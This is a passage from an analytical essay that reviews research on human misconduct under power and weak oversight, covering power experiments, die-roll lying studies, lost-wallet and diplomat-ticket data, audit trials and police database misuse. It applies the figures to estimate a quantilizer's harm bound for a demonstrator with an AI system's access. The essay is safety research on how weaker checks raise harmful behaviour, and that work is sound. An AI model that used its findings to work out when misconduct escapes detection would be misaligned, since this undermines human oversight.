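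The data behind this pattern have problems, however. Only ten of the 106 results are for visible behaviour and 13 for private behaviour. Four of the visible results come from two works by people with the surname Yang, one published and one unpublished. The experiments in both works have the same sample sizes and the same proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same data twice. The other six visible results are all positive, though, ranging from 0.45 to 1.04. Of the 13 private results, 11 are negative, but for five of those the published table gives a confidence interval that doesn't contain the estimate and appears to have the opposite sign. The difference between visible and private behaviour probably holds despite these problems, but its size is uncertain.

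The largest synthesis is *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, by Tyler Sabey and colleagues, which combined 1,712 effects from 432 manuscripts with nearly 270,000 participants. Power was more strongly linked to pursuing rewards than to ignoring threats, and it seemed to affect behavior mostly through emotion. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey compares power to caffeine because it increases whatever would normally be there. The research links power to helping and speaking up, and also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Because the synthesis averages such different outcomes, it is strong evidence of how bold powerful people are but very weak evidence of how often they do serious harm.

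In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) separated actual power, such as a chief executive's authority, from the feeling of having influence. Across 245 samples, the feeling predicted behaviour better. Actual power made people feel powerful, which reduced their inhibitions, but it also directly made them more inhibited, perhaps because real positions come with duties. An experiment that produces only the feeling would miss this direct effect. The effect also might not occur in someone who had the means to act but answered to no one.

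### Problems with the evidence

Many of these experiments don't give anyone power. In the recall method, some participants write about a time when they had power over another person, and others write about a time when someone had power over them. Of the 106 results that Zhu and colleagues collected, 66 relied on recalled or similar experiences. Giurge and colleagues point out that the recall task can reveal what the study is about, and participants may then act the way they think powerful people are supposed to act. Assigning people to be "manager" and "subordinate" has the same weakness. The Swiss game largely avoids it, because each leader saw only one version and did not know that others had more or less power.

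The behaviour that researchers measure can also have little to do with harm. In one experiment that MacLellan describes, people in the high-power group were more likely to draw an E on their own forehead so that it read correctly from their own point of view rather than an onlooker's. In another, which Giurge and colleagues cite, they were more likely to take a card at blackjack. These are reasonable ways to study attention and willingness to act, but they cannot show how many people would empty a bank account or read a stranger's messages.

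Replication is patchy. The most direct test of the Swiss game reproduced the effect of extra options but not that of extra followers. MacLellan looked for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment more than 40 years later and found none.

The largest extra gain from a single decision in the Swiss studies was $8.40, and the rules of the game allowed the leader to take it. Larger sums might tempt more people, but taking them would also hurt the victims more, which might deter some. The leaders were business students of about 21. MacLellan cites studies in which business and economics students cooperated less than nurses, so the Swiss rates may be too high for the general population. The multiplier could still be about right if power changes the rate by the same proportion in business students and the general population. Some researchers have studied older people in real jobs. LSE describes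 a field experiment with 108 managers and leaders over ten workdays, but it mainly examined how feeling powerful affects the managers themselves.

Fraud has damaged this field too. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who wrote several papers on power, admitted in 2011 to inventing data. The forum post *Notes on the Psychology of Power* advises readers to check or discard anything connected with Stapel. It includes a warning about a 2010 paper by Lammers and colleagues on whether power makes people judge others more strictly than themselves, although Lammers says the investigating committee cleared it. In 2019, Giurge and colleagues still cited a 2009 paper by Lammers and Stapel. The findings from the Swiss game don't depend on any of this work, which is another reason to give them more weight than the larger literature.

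The most famous experiment on power deserves almost no weight as evidence. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners. MacLellan recounts that the guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, kept them from using the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days.

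Random assignment helps little here because the study compared guards with prisoners, who had hardly any means of mistreating anyone. It had no second group of guards with less power or different instructions. There was also only one prison, and guards who see and copy one another are closer to a single observation than to many independent ones. The students knew what roles they were playing, and MacLellan notes that they acted as they believed real guards and prisoners would. Zimbardo served as the prison's superintendent, and Thibault Le Texier later found in the study's archives that the staff had told the guards how to treat prisoners. The cruelty could therefore have come from power, the role, the instructions or a few ringleaders. The study shows that such abuse can happen among students, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

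### What the effects imply for a multiplier on harm

Both versions of the payment game suggest that a modest increase in power roughly doubles the share of people who enrich themselves at others' expense. It would be a mistake to assume that the rate of a much rarer harm would also double. If 39 per cent of people already do something, that share can grow by a factor of at most about 2.6 before it reaches 100 per cent. The rate of a rarer act could grow by a much larger factor.

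A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose people's readiness to do a particular harm follows a bell curve, and those above some threshold do it. Let *z* be the threshold in standard deviations above the average, and let power shift everyone by *d*. The new rate is

1 − Φ(*z* − *d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Going from 39 to 78 per cent requires a *d* of 1.05. A harm that one person in 100,000 would do has a *z* of 4.26. After the same shift, the threshold is only 3.21 standard deviations above the average, and 65 people in 100,000 are over it.

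The table applies this calculation to three starting rates. The first column of multipliers uses a shift of 0.37, Zhu and colleagues' estimate for unseen helping, and assumes that being less helpful and being more harmful are the same tendency. The last column assumes that power leaves the average unchanged but makes people differ by 20 per cent more, as it might if it amplifies existing traits. The 20 per cent figure is illustrative.

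| Harm rate before the increase in power | Multiplier if everyone shifts by 0.37 | Multiplier if everyone shifts by 1.05 | Multiplier if the spread grows by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 | 21 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9 | 65 | 19 |

The second Swiss study shows a hint of this pattern. Extra power multiplied the share of leaders who were ever antisocial by 1.5, and the share who were antisocial at least half the time by 2.6. The last column also shows why the lack of an average effect on helping is only weakly reassuring.

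The largest of these figures would greatly raise a quantilizer's bound on harm. In the earlier example, a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a q of 0.01 gave a bound of one harmful act in 1,000 decisions. If that rate came from people with ordinary power, and the demonstrator's power multiplied it by 65, the bound would be about one in 15.

There are good reasons to distrust the estimate of 65. Part of the shift behind it came from a bigger prize, and the bell curve is a guess about people no experiment has sampled. Somebody who takes three dollars from a fellow student, in a game that allows it, may be no more likely than anyone else to commit sabotage or murder. If serious harm comes mainly from a small group with unusual motives, the behaviour of everyone else is a poor guide to it. On the other hand, the experiments compared one follower with three and three options with four. These are tiny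 increases in power compared with an AI system's access, and no study shows whether the effect levels off or keeps growing with larger ones. A multiplier of about two has direct experimental support, but only for petty selfishness. For rare and serious harms, the same data are compatible with a multiplier close to one or in the tens.

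## What people do when checks are removed

The payment games varied how much power leaders had, and no leader faced a penalty for any choice. To isolate the effect of a check, researchers have to keep people's power the same and change only the chance that someone catches or punishes them. Plato posed this as a thought experiment about a magic ring, and economists can run a version of it with a die.

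### A die that nobody else sees

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich a die to roll in private. Students who reported a number from one to five received that many Swiss francs, and those who reported a six received nothing. They could roll again to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. The experimenters stayed out of the room, so nobody could prove that a particular student had lied.

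Lying is easier to detect across the whole group than in one person, because each number should make up about 16.7 per cent of honest reports. Among 389 first-time participants, only 6.4 per cent reported a six, which paid nothing, while 27 per cent reported a four and 35 per cent a five.

A six paid nothing, so nobody had a reason to lie about rolling one, and every report of a six is probably true. Honest people roll a six one time in six, and 6.4 per cent of the group reported one, so the honest share is 6 × 6.4, or about 39 per cent. Full liars claim five francs whatever they roll. Reports of a five exceeded the honest rate by 18.3 percentage points, and since a sixth of the full liars would have rolled a five anyway, their share is at most 18.3 × 6/5, or 22 per cent. Most of the others lied by less than they could have, or lied only after some rolls. The surplus of fours comes from people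 who wanted more money but didn't want to claim the maximum.

The estimate of 39 per cent is rough because it depends on just 25 students who reported a six. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The estimate also measures honesty only when a few francs are at stake.

Selecting for a goal can increase dishonesty even in this simple game. At least 29 per cent of all reports must have been false, because fours and fives together exceeded the share expected from honest reporting by 29 percentage points. Among reports of a five, at least 52 per cent were false. A quantilizer that used these reports as its base distribution, ranked them by payment and kept the top third would therefore produce false reports much more often than the students did.

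Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also tripled the payments, which made no clear difference. Neither did taking the money from another student instead of the experimenters, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. In another version, students took coins out of an envelope, sealed it and dropped it anonymously into a box, so that the experimenters couldn't find out what each person had claimed. By the same calculation, 39 per cent of these students were honest, compared with 34 per cent of those whose envelopes the experimenters could trace.

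Some people show this restraint even when they could take the full amount without lying. When 34 students could choose a payment from zero to five francs, with no die roll to report, five took less than the maximum.

Experience had a larger effect than anonymity. Among 111 students who took part in two separate sessions, the share reporting a four or five rose from 52 per cent to 77 per cent. The estimated share of full liars reached 42 per cent the second time, and the honest share was between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the method. Some students may have believed that lying had no consequences only after seeing none in the first session.

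### What the two large syntheses found

Many researchers have since used the same task. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest included bankers, children and nuns. To compare dice, coins and draws from an urn, they put every report on a scale where −1 is the lowest possible payment, 0 is the average payment from honest reporting and 1 is the highest possible payment. For a payment π above the honest average E, the score is

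(π − E) / (π_max − E).

The average score was 0.234, which means that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a die that pays $1 to $6, people would average $3.50 if everyone were honest, $6 if everyone lied as much as possible, and $4.09 at the average score.

The size of the reward had little effect. Across studies in which the most a person could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, an extra dollar changed the score by between −0.005 and 0.003. If conscience is fixed, Becker's model would predict that the score rises steadily with the reward.

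People lied slightly less when they reported repeatedly, which seems to contradict the Zurich result. The results may differ because a student who reports many times in one sitting worries that a long run of high numbers will look suspicious, while one who comes back later starts afresh. An AI system is more like the second student if each of its decisions looks unremarkable on its own.

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments from articles that appeared by the end of January 2018, including two kinds of task that Abeler and colleagues left out. Their average for die-roll tasks was 0.30 on a similar scale. They estimated that 52 per cent of people lied to any degree in die-roll tasks and 30 per cent in coin-flip tasks. Some of this gap may exist because a die lets people exaggerate a little, while a coin allows only a complete lie. The two syntheses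 share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticised these percentages in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada. In one study that Gerlach and colleagues had coded as 100 per cent liars, 60 students each flipped a coin four times and none reported the lowest result. Only about four of them should have had that result, so the estimate depended on those few people. In another study, where the reward for lying was a piece of chocolate, 18 per cent of people lied. The average included this study 48 times, once for each of three conditions in 16 countries. Counting it once would raise the coin-flip figure from 30 to 35 per cent.

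A reply to the critics corrected some errors in the synthesis, but the new estimates, 50 per cent for dice and 30 per cent for coins, were barely different from the old ones. The critics' main point still holds. An average over whatever experiments people happened to run isn't the rate at which humans lie, because there is no single rate. How often people lie depends on who they are, what they are lying for, and how easily they can excuse it.

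The wider field has serious problems. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical tests from articles in the synthesis by Gerlach and colleagues, and estimated that only 38 per cent of the significant results would replicate. The field has also had fraud allegations and retractions. These problems mostly affect claims about what makes people cheat more or less, since a researcher who finds no such effect may not publish. Estimates of the overall level of lying in die-roll tasks are more reliable. Researchers know in advance what results to expect from honest reporting, many separate laboratories have found the same pattern, and Abeler and colleagues obtained the original data for 54 of their 90 studies.

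### Why people hold back

When people report a die roll that only they can see, the experimenter can't prove that any one of them lied, but may suspect those who claim the highest payment. Abeler and colleagues tested whether this suspicion affects lying in experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two results. When the share of high-paying draws in the urn rose from 10 to 60 per cent, which made a false report easier to believe, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points.

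In another experiment, people lied less when a computer made the draw, which let the researchers see later which answers were false but not who had given them. Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues tested fit the evidence, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest. The second motive would matter little to the imagined demonstrator, because nobody could judge their honesty. The die-roll figures may therefore be somewhat too favourable.

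Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a later study in which about 40 per cent of people were fully honest. Some of the others kept rolling until they got the result they wanted, although lying would have been quicker. They seem to have wanted to see themselves as honest. That kind of restraint might persist without any outside checks, but it is weak because they still end up with the money.

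### Games that allow taking

Dictator games give people a more direct way to take money than lying about a die. One person decides how to split money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, most people give something, and researchers long read this as evidence of generosity. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List changed the options for nearly 200 people. Each player received $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share or keep. About 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, about 35 per cent gave. When they could take all $5, only about 10 per cent gave, and many took money instead.

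Much of the giving in the standard game therefore depended on which options people had. If the least generous option is to give nothing, people who don't want to look mean will give a little, but if the worst option is to take $5, giving nothing already looks decent. This matters for AI systems because wide access adds options, many of them worse than anything an ordinary clerk could do. A person given such access may behave worse simply because the worst available option is worse.

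But List found that when both players had worked for their money, about two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. People seem to respect earned property more than money handed out by an experimenter, so games with free money probably overstate how readily people would take someone's savings.

### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested temptation outside the laboratory in *Civic honesty around the globe*. They handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, theatre or public office, said they had found it on the street, and left without giving a name. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then checked whether anyone wrote to the owner.

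People reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held $94.15, people reported 46 per cent of those with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one. Only 18 per cent of a separate sample of 299 people predicted that reporting would rise with the money. On average, they guessed that 73 per cent of Americans would report a wallet without money and 55 per cent would report one with the larger sum. Among academic economists, 29 per cent predicted a rise, but on average they still guessed that reporting would fall slightly.

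Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect of money was about the same whether or not security cameras or other people were present, and across American states with different laws on lost property. In the reported wallets that the researchers checked, people had returned more than 98 per cent of the cash.

Two other motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief, fit better. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than an otherwise identical wallet without one, and a key matters only to the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. If conscience, the *m* in Becker's model, grows with the gain, a bigger prize can make an offence less likely. This is an encouraging sign of how a person with an AI system's access would behave, because the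 largest thefts would also feel the most like stealing.

That pattern shouldn't be extended from $94 to millions. The study also tested people at work and, as Scientific American points out, doesn't show what passers-by would do. An employee who accepts a wallet across a counter has taken on a small duty, perhaps in view of colleagues. Reporting rates also varied widely between countries, from 14 per cent of wallets to 76 per cent. And people who don't report a wallet aren't always stealing it. Laziness is a better explanation than greed for why most of the wallets without money went unreported.

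### Diplomats who did not have to pay

For years, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because diplomatic immunity protected them. Police still wrote tickets, so the city had a record of how diplomats behaved when they couldn't be punished. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses this record to study about 1,700 diplomats from 149 countries. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

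In October 2002, the US State Department let New York City take the diplomatic licence plates from any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by over 98 per cent. The same analysis with paid tickets included implies a fall of about 97 per cent, which suggests that diplomats parked illegally less often rather than just paying more of their tickets.

Before the change, behaviour varied widely. Kuwait's nine diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, and Egypt's 24 averaged 141. The ten missions with the highest rates had about 5 per cent of the diplomats and 37 per cent of the unpaid tickets, by Fisman and Miguel's figures for each country. Another 22 missions had rates that rounded to zero, including those of Britain, Canada, Colombia, Sweden and Japan, which had 47 diplomats. For a few of these missions, the low rate is weak evidence of good behaviour. Turkey's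 diplomats often broke the rules but paid their fines, and some missions were so small that the two legal spaces each country received may have been enough.

Diplomats from countries that experts rate as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. The predicted number was about five times as high at Nigeria's corruption score as at Norway's. Enforcement cut the number of unpaid tickets by a factor of more than 50. Choosing the right person could help a designer who wanted a trustworthy demonstrator, but in this setting a penalty had a much larger effect.

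Violations also rose the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among diplomats from less corrupt countries, who started from a low rate. Fisman and Miguel report an average increase of 8.4 per cent for each extra month. However, their table labels the variable as the logarithm of time, which would mean that violations rise by only about 6 per cent each time the length of stay doubles. Over two years, violations would rise more than sixfold on the first reading and by about 30 per cent on the second. Both increases are consistent with the behaviour of the Zurich students, who lied more when they came back.

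This is the closest that ordinary evidence comes to Glaucon's ring, because officials knew, many of them for years, that the law couldn't punish them. No comparison group kept its immunity from enforcement, and violations had already dropped once after the attacks of September 2001, but such a large, rapid fall is hard to explain except by enforcement. Home governments could have punished offenders, although Fisman and Miguel found little sign that they did. The larger limit is that these were only parking offences. The most common was stopping in a loading zone, and only 7 per cent involved a fire hydrant. People who park illegally without guilt may still be unwilling to cause serious harm.

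### Audits of village roads and town halls

The stakes are higher with money for public works, and in two large studies of it, audits were assigned at random. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its normal annual budget. A small local team bought the materials and hired the workers, so it had many chances to steal.

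Before construction began, Olken randomly chose some areas and told the villages there that government auditors were certain to come. The 325 villages in the other areas kept the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent. Afterwards, engineers dug samples out of every road to estimate how much material it contained, asked suppliers about prices, and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Olken counted the gap between the resulting cost estimate and the village's own accounts as missing money. He also built several test roads to work out how much material is lost in honest construction, so that ordinary waste wouldn't count as theft.

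Making an audit certain cut missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. But officials also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a kind of favouritism that auditors were less likely to object to.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when everyone knew the auditors were coming, probably because detection had few consequences. Most of what the auditors found was faulty procedure, which doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. The main threat was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. In Becker's terms, Olken raised the chance of an inspection from 4 to 100 per cent, but the chance of conviction stayed low.

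Olken also tried to get villagers to watch their own officials by sending out hundreds of invitations per village to the meetings where officials explained their spending. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent but had little effect on the total amount missing. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that encouraging participation reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. If people stop watching once they think an authority is doing it, the effects of several checks can't simply be added together.

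Even the villages with a 4 per cent chance of an audit had to account for their spending in public before they received the next payment. The 27.7 per cent is therefore the share that went missing under weak checks, and the experiment doesn't show how much would go missing with none.

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose municipalities and audit how they spend federal money, and some are chosen more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the lottery determines which group a municipality is in, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Across nearly 2,000 municipalities, an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action against officials about 20 per cent more likely. The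 researchers attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

Eight per cent is small, but it measures only how much a past audit adds to the effect of knowing that one might happen, for instance by convincing a mayor that the threat is real. Every municipality in the study was already in the lottery and knew it might be selected, so the figure doesn't include the full effect of having auditors.

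### A warning to hospital staff

The hospital trial involved the access most like an AI system's, because employees could open records they had no reason to see. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees of a large American medical centre who had looked at a patient's record without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night it happened and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (about 2 per cent) later did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40 per cent).

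The email told people that somebody had noticed, but it didn't take away anyone's access or announce a punishment. Most of those who stopped must have cared about being noticed, either because they feared for their jobs or because the message reminded them that the access was wrong, and the trial can't show which. The 40 per cent figure applies to people who had already accessed records improperly at least once, not to hospital staff in general. The trial covered a single hospital, and Culbertson ran a company that sells software for detecting such access. Still, the difference between 4 people and 90 is far too large to be chance.

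### Who applies for the job

Removing a check can also change who wants the position. Researchers can study this by giving people the private die task before they choose a career. In two such studies, one in India and one in Denmark, researchers asked students about working for the government and got opposite results. Abeler and colleagues list 826 participants for the Indian study and 862 for the Danish one.

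In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that students in India who appeared to cheat more on repeated die rolls were more likely to want a government job. Government nurses who seemed to cheat more on the same task were more often absent from work without a good reason, which suggests that lying about a die has some connection with misconduct in a real post. Choosing applicants by ability would not have screened out dishonest ones, because the more able applicants were no more honest.

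Barfort, Harmon, Hjorth and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that the more honest students in Denmark wanted to work for the government. Dishonest students cared more about money and preferred private firms, which paid better. The researchers concluded that higher government salaries would attract more dishonest applicants.

The obvious explanation is that people who want money go where they expect to find it. An Indian student could expect a government post to bring bribes and little supervision, while a Danish student could expect little beyond a modest salary. Both studies measured what students said they wanted, not what they later did, and two countries are too few to confirm the explanation. If it is right, though, the imagined demonstrator's position would attract the wrong people because it offers great scope for private gain at little risk, and someone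 picked at random would probably be safer than a volunteer.

### How far behaviour moves, and what remains

The four studies of real institutions give very different answers about the effect of a check.

| Study | Behaviour | With the stronger check | With the weaker check or none | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisman and Miguel | Unpaid parking tickets | Cars could lose their plates | Immunity from any penalty | More than 50 |
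| Jiang and colleagues | Staff who opened records again | 2% | 40% | About 22 |
| Olken | Share of road money missing | 19.2% | 27.7% | 1.4 |
| Avis and colleagues | Municipal corruption | Audited before | First audit | 1.1 |

The ratio of misconduct without a check to misconduct with it is large where the check had quick, personal consequences. Diplomats lost something they used every day, and hospital staff heard within hours that someone knew what they had done. The ratio is small where auditors came but seldom punished anyone, and where the comparison group still had other checks. So there is no standard multiplier for removing a check. Petty misconduct could rise twentyfold or more in a group that behaves well because effective checks restrain it, while a group whose checks were weak already behaves much as it would without them.

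Many people stay honest even when they can't be caught. Perhaps a third report a die roll truthfully when they could safely lie, and on average people forgo about three quarters of the money they could gain by lying. Villages that faced only a slight chance of an audit still spent most of their road money on the road. Glaucon's claim in Plato's Republic that everyone would use a ring of invisibility to do wrong is false for small temptations.

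This is less comforting for a quantilizer. With q = 0.01, its bound is useless for any harm that people do in more than one decision in 100. People lie for a few dollars far more often than that once detection is gone. Looking at private records was also far above that level among hospital staff who had already done it. The guarantee can be useful only for acts that people almost never commit even when nobody could catch them. Murder and mass sabotage may well be such acts, since conscience presumably restrains people more from these than from misreporting a die roll, but no experiment can ethically remove the checks to find out.

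## Misuse of police, intelligence and company data

Police officers, intelligence analysts and engineers at technology companies can often look up almost anyone within seconds, without asking for permission. Many of their systems log each search, and they can be fired for an improper one, a risk the imagined demonstrator would not face. Calculating a rate of misuse from those logs is hard, as the Dutch police found in 2026.

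### 1,700 searches about one murder

In August 2025 a man killed a 17-year-old girl, Lisa, as she cycled home on the outskirts of Amsterdam. By early September the Dutch police had specific reports that staff were looking up the case without good reason, and details had leaked to the media. Internal investigators found that about 1,700 employees had searched for the case.

Justice minister David Van Weel (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, told parliament on 3 March that "in many cases" these police employees probably had no work-related need to search, and called this unacceptable. That afternoon, NL Times' *1,700 police staff looked into confidential files* (2026) left out the minister's qualification and reported that all 1,700 had looked without a valid reason.

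One of the minister's two mistakes was to refer in places to the girl's case file, when the employees had only searched general police systems. Those systems showed control-room messages, officers' first findings at the scene and the first steps of the investigation, according to *Vragen van het lid Mutluer* (Mutluer and Van Weel, 2026), an MP's written questions with the minister's answers. *Vragen van de leden Mathlouti en Van der Werf* (Mathlouti, Van der Werf and Van Weel, 2026) explains that opening a complete file takes separate permission, which only a small group receives for each case. The police deliberately keep the general systems open to many staff, because fast information helps officers catch suspects soon after a crime.

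The more serious mistake was that nobody had yet asked the 1,700 employees why they had searched. On 9 March the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security explained that the inquiry was supposed to find out whether any of the searches were improper. Dutch News' *Van Weel apologises to police accused of accessing murder case* reports that the minister apologised and that senior police chiefs withdrew the letter they had sent to all 1,700.

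*Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) gave the final account on 3 July. The police never traced the leak. Managers had talked to the employees about their searches, and the minister sorted the employees into three groups by their explanations, ranking the groups by size but giving no numbers. The largest group had a good explanation, such as that they were on call or might have had to go to the scene. A smaller group had a weaker explanation or hadn't understood the rules, though those without a clear need did reflect on what they had done. The smallest group could not justify the search, and either showed too little reflection or had done such things repeatedly.

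Given that ordering, if managers spoke to all 1,700, the smallest group can contain at most a third of them, and the two smaller groups together at most two thirds. *Jaarverantwoording*, the annual report of the Dutch police, puts the force at 66,658 full-time posts at the end of 2025.

| What counts as misuse | Employees | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Any search for the case | About 1,700 | 2.6% |
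| A search without a clear justification | Fewer than 1,134 | Under 1.7% |
| An unjustified search by someone who showed little reflection or did it repeatedly | Fewer than 567 | Under 0.9% |
| Leaking the case to the media | Nobody identified | Unknown |

The shares are approximate. They are slightly too high because some staff work part-time, so the force has more people than posts. But about 13,300 posts are in support work such as IT and personnel. If none of those employees could search the systems, 1,700 would be 3.2 per cent of the remaining posts.

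The final sorting combined whether employees had needed to search with whether they regretted it. An employee who had looked out of curiosity and regretted it would probably have ended up in the middle group, so the number who searched without any need could be well above the number in the smallest group. Employees were also explaining themselves to their own managers, months after the event and during a public row in which the police leadership had apologised to staff. Few people would confess in that setting. Some may have misunderstood the rules, though. In Security Management's *Gezamenlijk actieplan voor sterkere positie voor politiecollega's*, a police union official says that staff don't always know which searches are allowed.

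These percentages describe searches for a single case that was national news, so they aren't annual base rates. In a full year, police staff have many other people to be curious about. The force took 183 disciplinary measures for mishandling information across all cases in 2024. That number equals about 0.3 per cent of its posts at the end of 2025 and a ninth of the number of employees who searched for Lisa.

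### When half the users look suspicious

In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor examined how police had used the state's driver's licence database, which holds photographs and home addresses, in the year to June 2012. Investigations had found that 88 law enforcement employees misused the data, or 0.8 per cent of the roughly 11,000 law enforcement users.

The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor also looked for odd patterns in the search log. It reported that over half of the users had looked up people with their own name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex. The rate of misuse therefore depends on whether one counts these suspicious searches or only proven misuse, which was 0.8 per cent.

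Neither is a good estimate. The patterns can flag legitimate searches, since an officer called Anderson will eventually stop another Anderson, and one who investigates domestic violence may have good reason to search mostly for men. They would also miss an officer who looked up one neighbour or one former partner with a different surname. According to the minutes of a 2013 hearing at the Minnesota Legislature, the auditor could not determine whether the questionable searches were misuse or legitimate work.

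Minnesota police employees who misused databases seem to have faced few consequences. MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports that the state's public safety department disclosed only a handful of disciplinary cases for such misuse between 2013 and 2015.

### Rates per person and per search

A New Zealand police officer ran about 2,954 checks on the police database while off duty. IPCA's *Tamaki Makaurau officer found to have made approximately 2,954 checks* (2025), a summary by the country's independent police watchdog, traces the case to a complaint that the officer had read someone's records and passed private details to an agency the person belonged to. The officer had also looked up himself, a relative and other police employees. He couldn't remember why he had made many of the checks but believed most were for work. The investigators found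 no clear work-related reason for them and called them unjustified. They found serious misconduct but not enough for a prosecution, and he no longer works for the police.

This officer counts as one offender, but his improper searches could outnumber those of hundreds of colleagues combined. In a hypothetical example, two forces each have 1,000 officers and make a million searches a year. In the first, one officer makes 2,954 improper searches and nobody else makes any, so 0.1 per cent of officers misuse the system and 0.3 per cent of searches are improper. In the second, 100 officers each look up one former partner, so 10 per cent of officers misuse the system but only 0.01 per cent of searches are improper. The second force's misuse rate is a hundred times higher per officer but about thirty times lower per search.

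A quantilizer's bound depends on the rate of improper searches per decision. With q = 0.01, a base distribution learned from the first force could lead to improper searches in up to 30 per cent of decisions, and one learned from the second in up to 1 per cent. A model trained on everything a force does would learn most from the officers who search most, including one who spends his evenings searching the database. If designers copy only one person, the rate per person matters because it is the chance that they picked an abuser, and that choice would affect every later decision.

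Minnesota is one of the few places where both rates can be estimated. MPR News' *Auditor* (2013) reports that officers looked up more than 1.4 million licence records in a year, or about 127 per user. If each of the 88 proven offenders had made just one improper search, the rate would be about 1 in 16,000 searches, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have a bound of 0.6 per cent. If each of the 5,500 or more users with questionable patterns had made one, the rate would be at least 1 in 255 and the bound 39 per cent. The data therefore don't establish whether the quantilizer would be nearly harmless or close to useless. Repeat offenders would raise both estimates.

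### What the counts leave out

*Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*, a 2016 Associated Press investigation, gives the widest count of police snooping in the United States. Reporters requested records of database misuse from all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. Between 2013 and 2015, misuse led to more than 325 firings, suspensions or resignations. More than 250 other cases ended in a reprimand, counselling or another light penalty, and in over 90 others the records didn't specify the type of discipline.

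That makes at least 665 cases in three years. The FBI's main crime database alone handled about 14 million transactions a day at the time, or about 15 billion over the three years. The resulting rate of one disciplinary case per 23 million transactions is almost meaningless, because a case can involve dozens of searches, many of the cases concerned other databases, and, most importantly, the number of disciplined officers depends on how hard anyone looked. Minnesota's auditor flagged at least eight times as many people in that state alone in one year.

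The Associated Press called its own tally an undercount. Some departments produced no records, and some states refused to answer or said they didn't keep track. Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in two years without describing them, and Colorado disclosed about 35. Neither state said what punishment followed. The FBI audited a sample of local departments every three years but did not count how often officers misused its data.

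Someone first has to notice an improper search, which is hard because logs record who looked up whom and when, but usually not why. Officials in Illinois told the reporters that if officers in one agency made 10,000 queries in a month, they would have no way to spot the improper ones unless someone complained. A Delaware official said that no system could stop an officer from looking up an ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might really have come to police attention.

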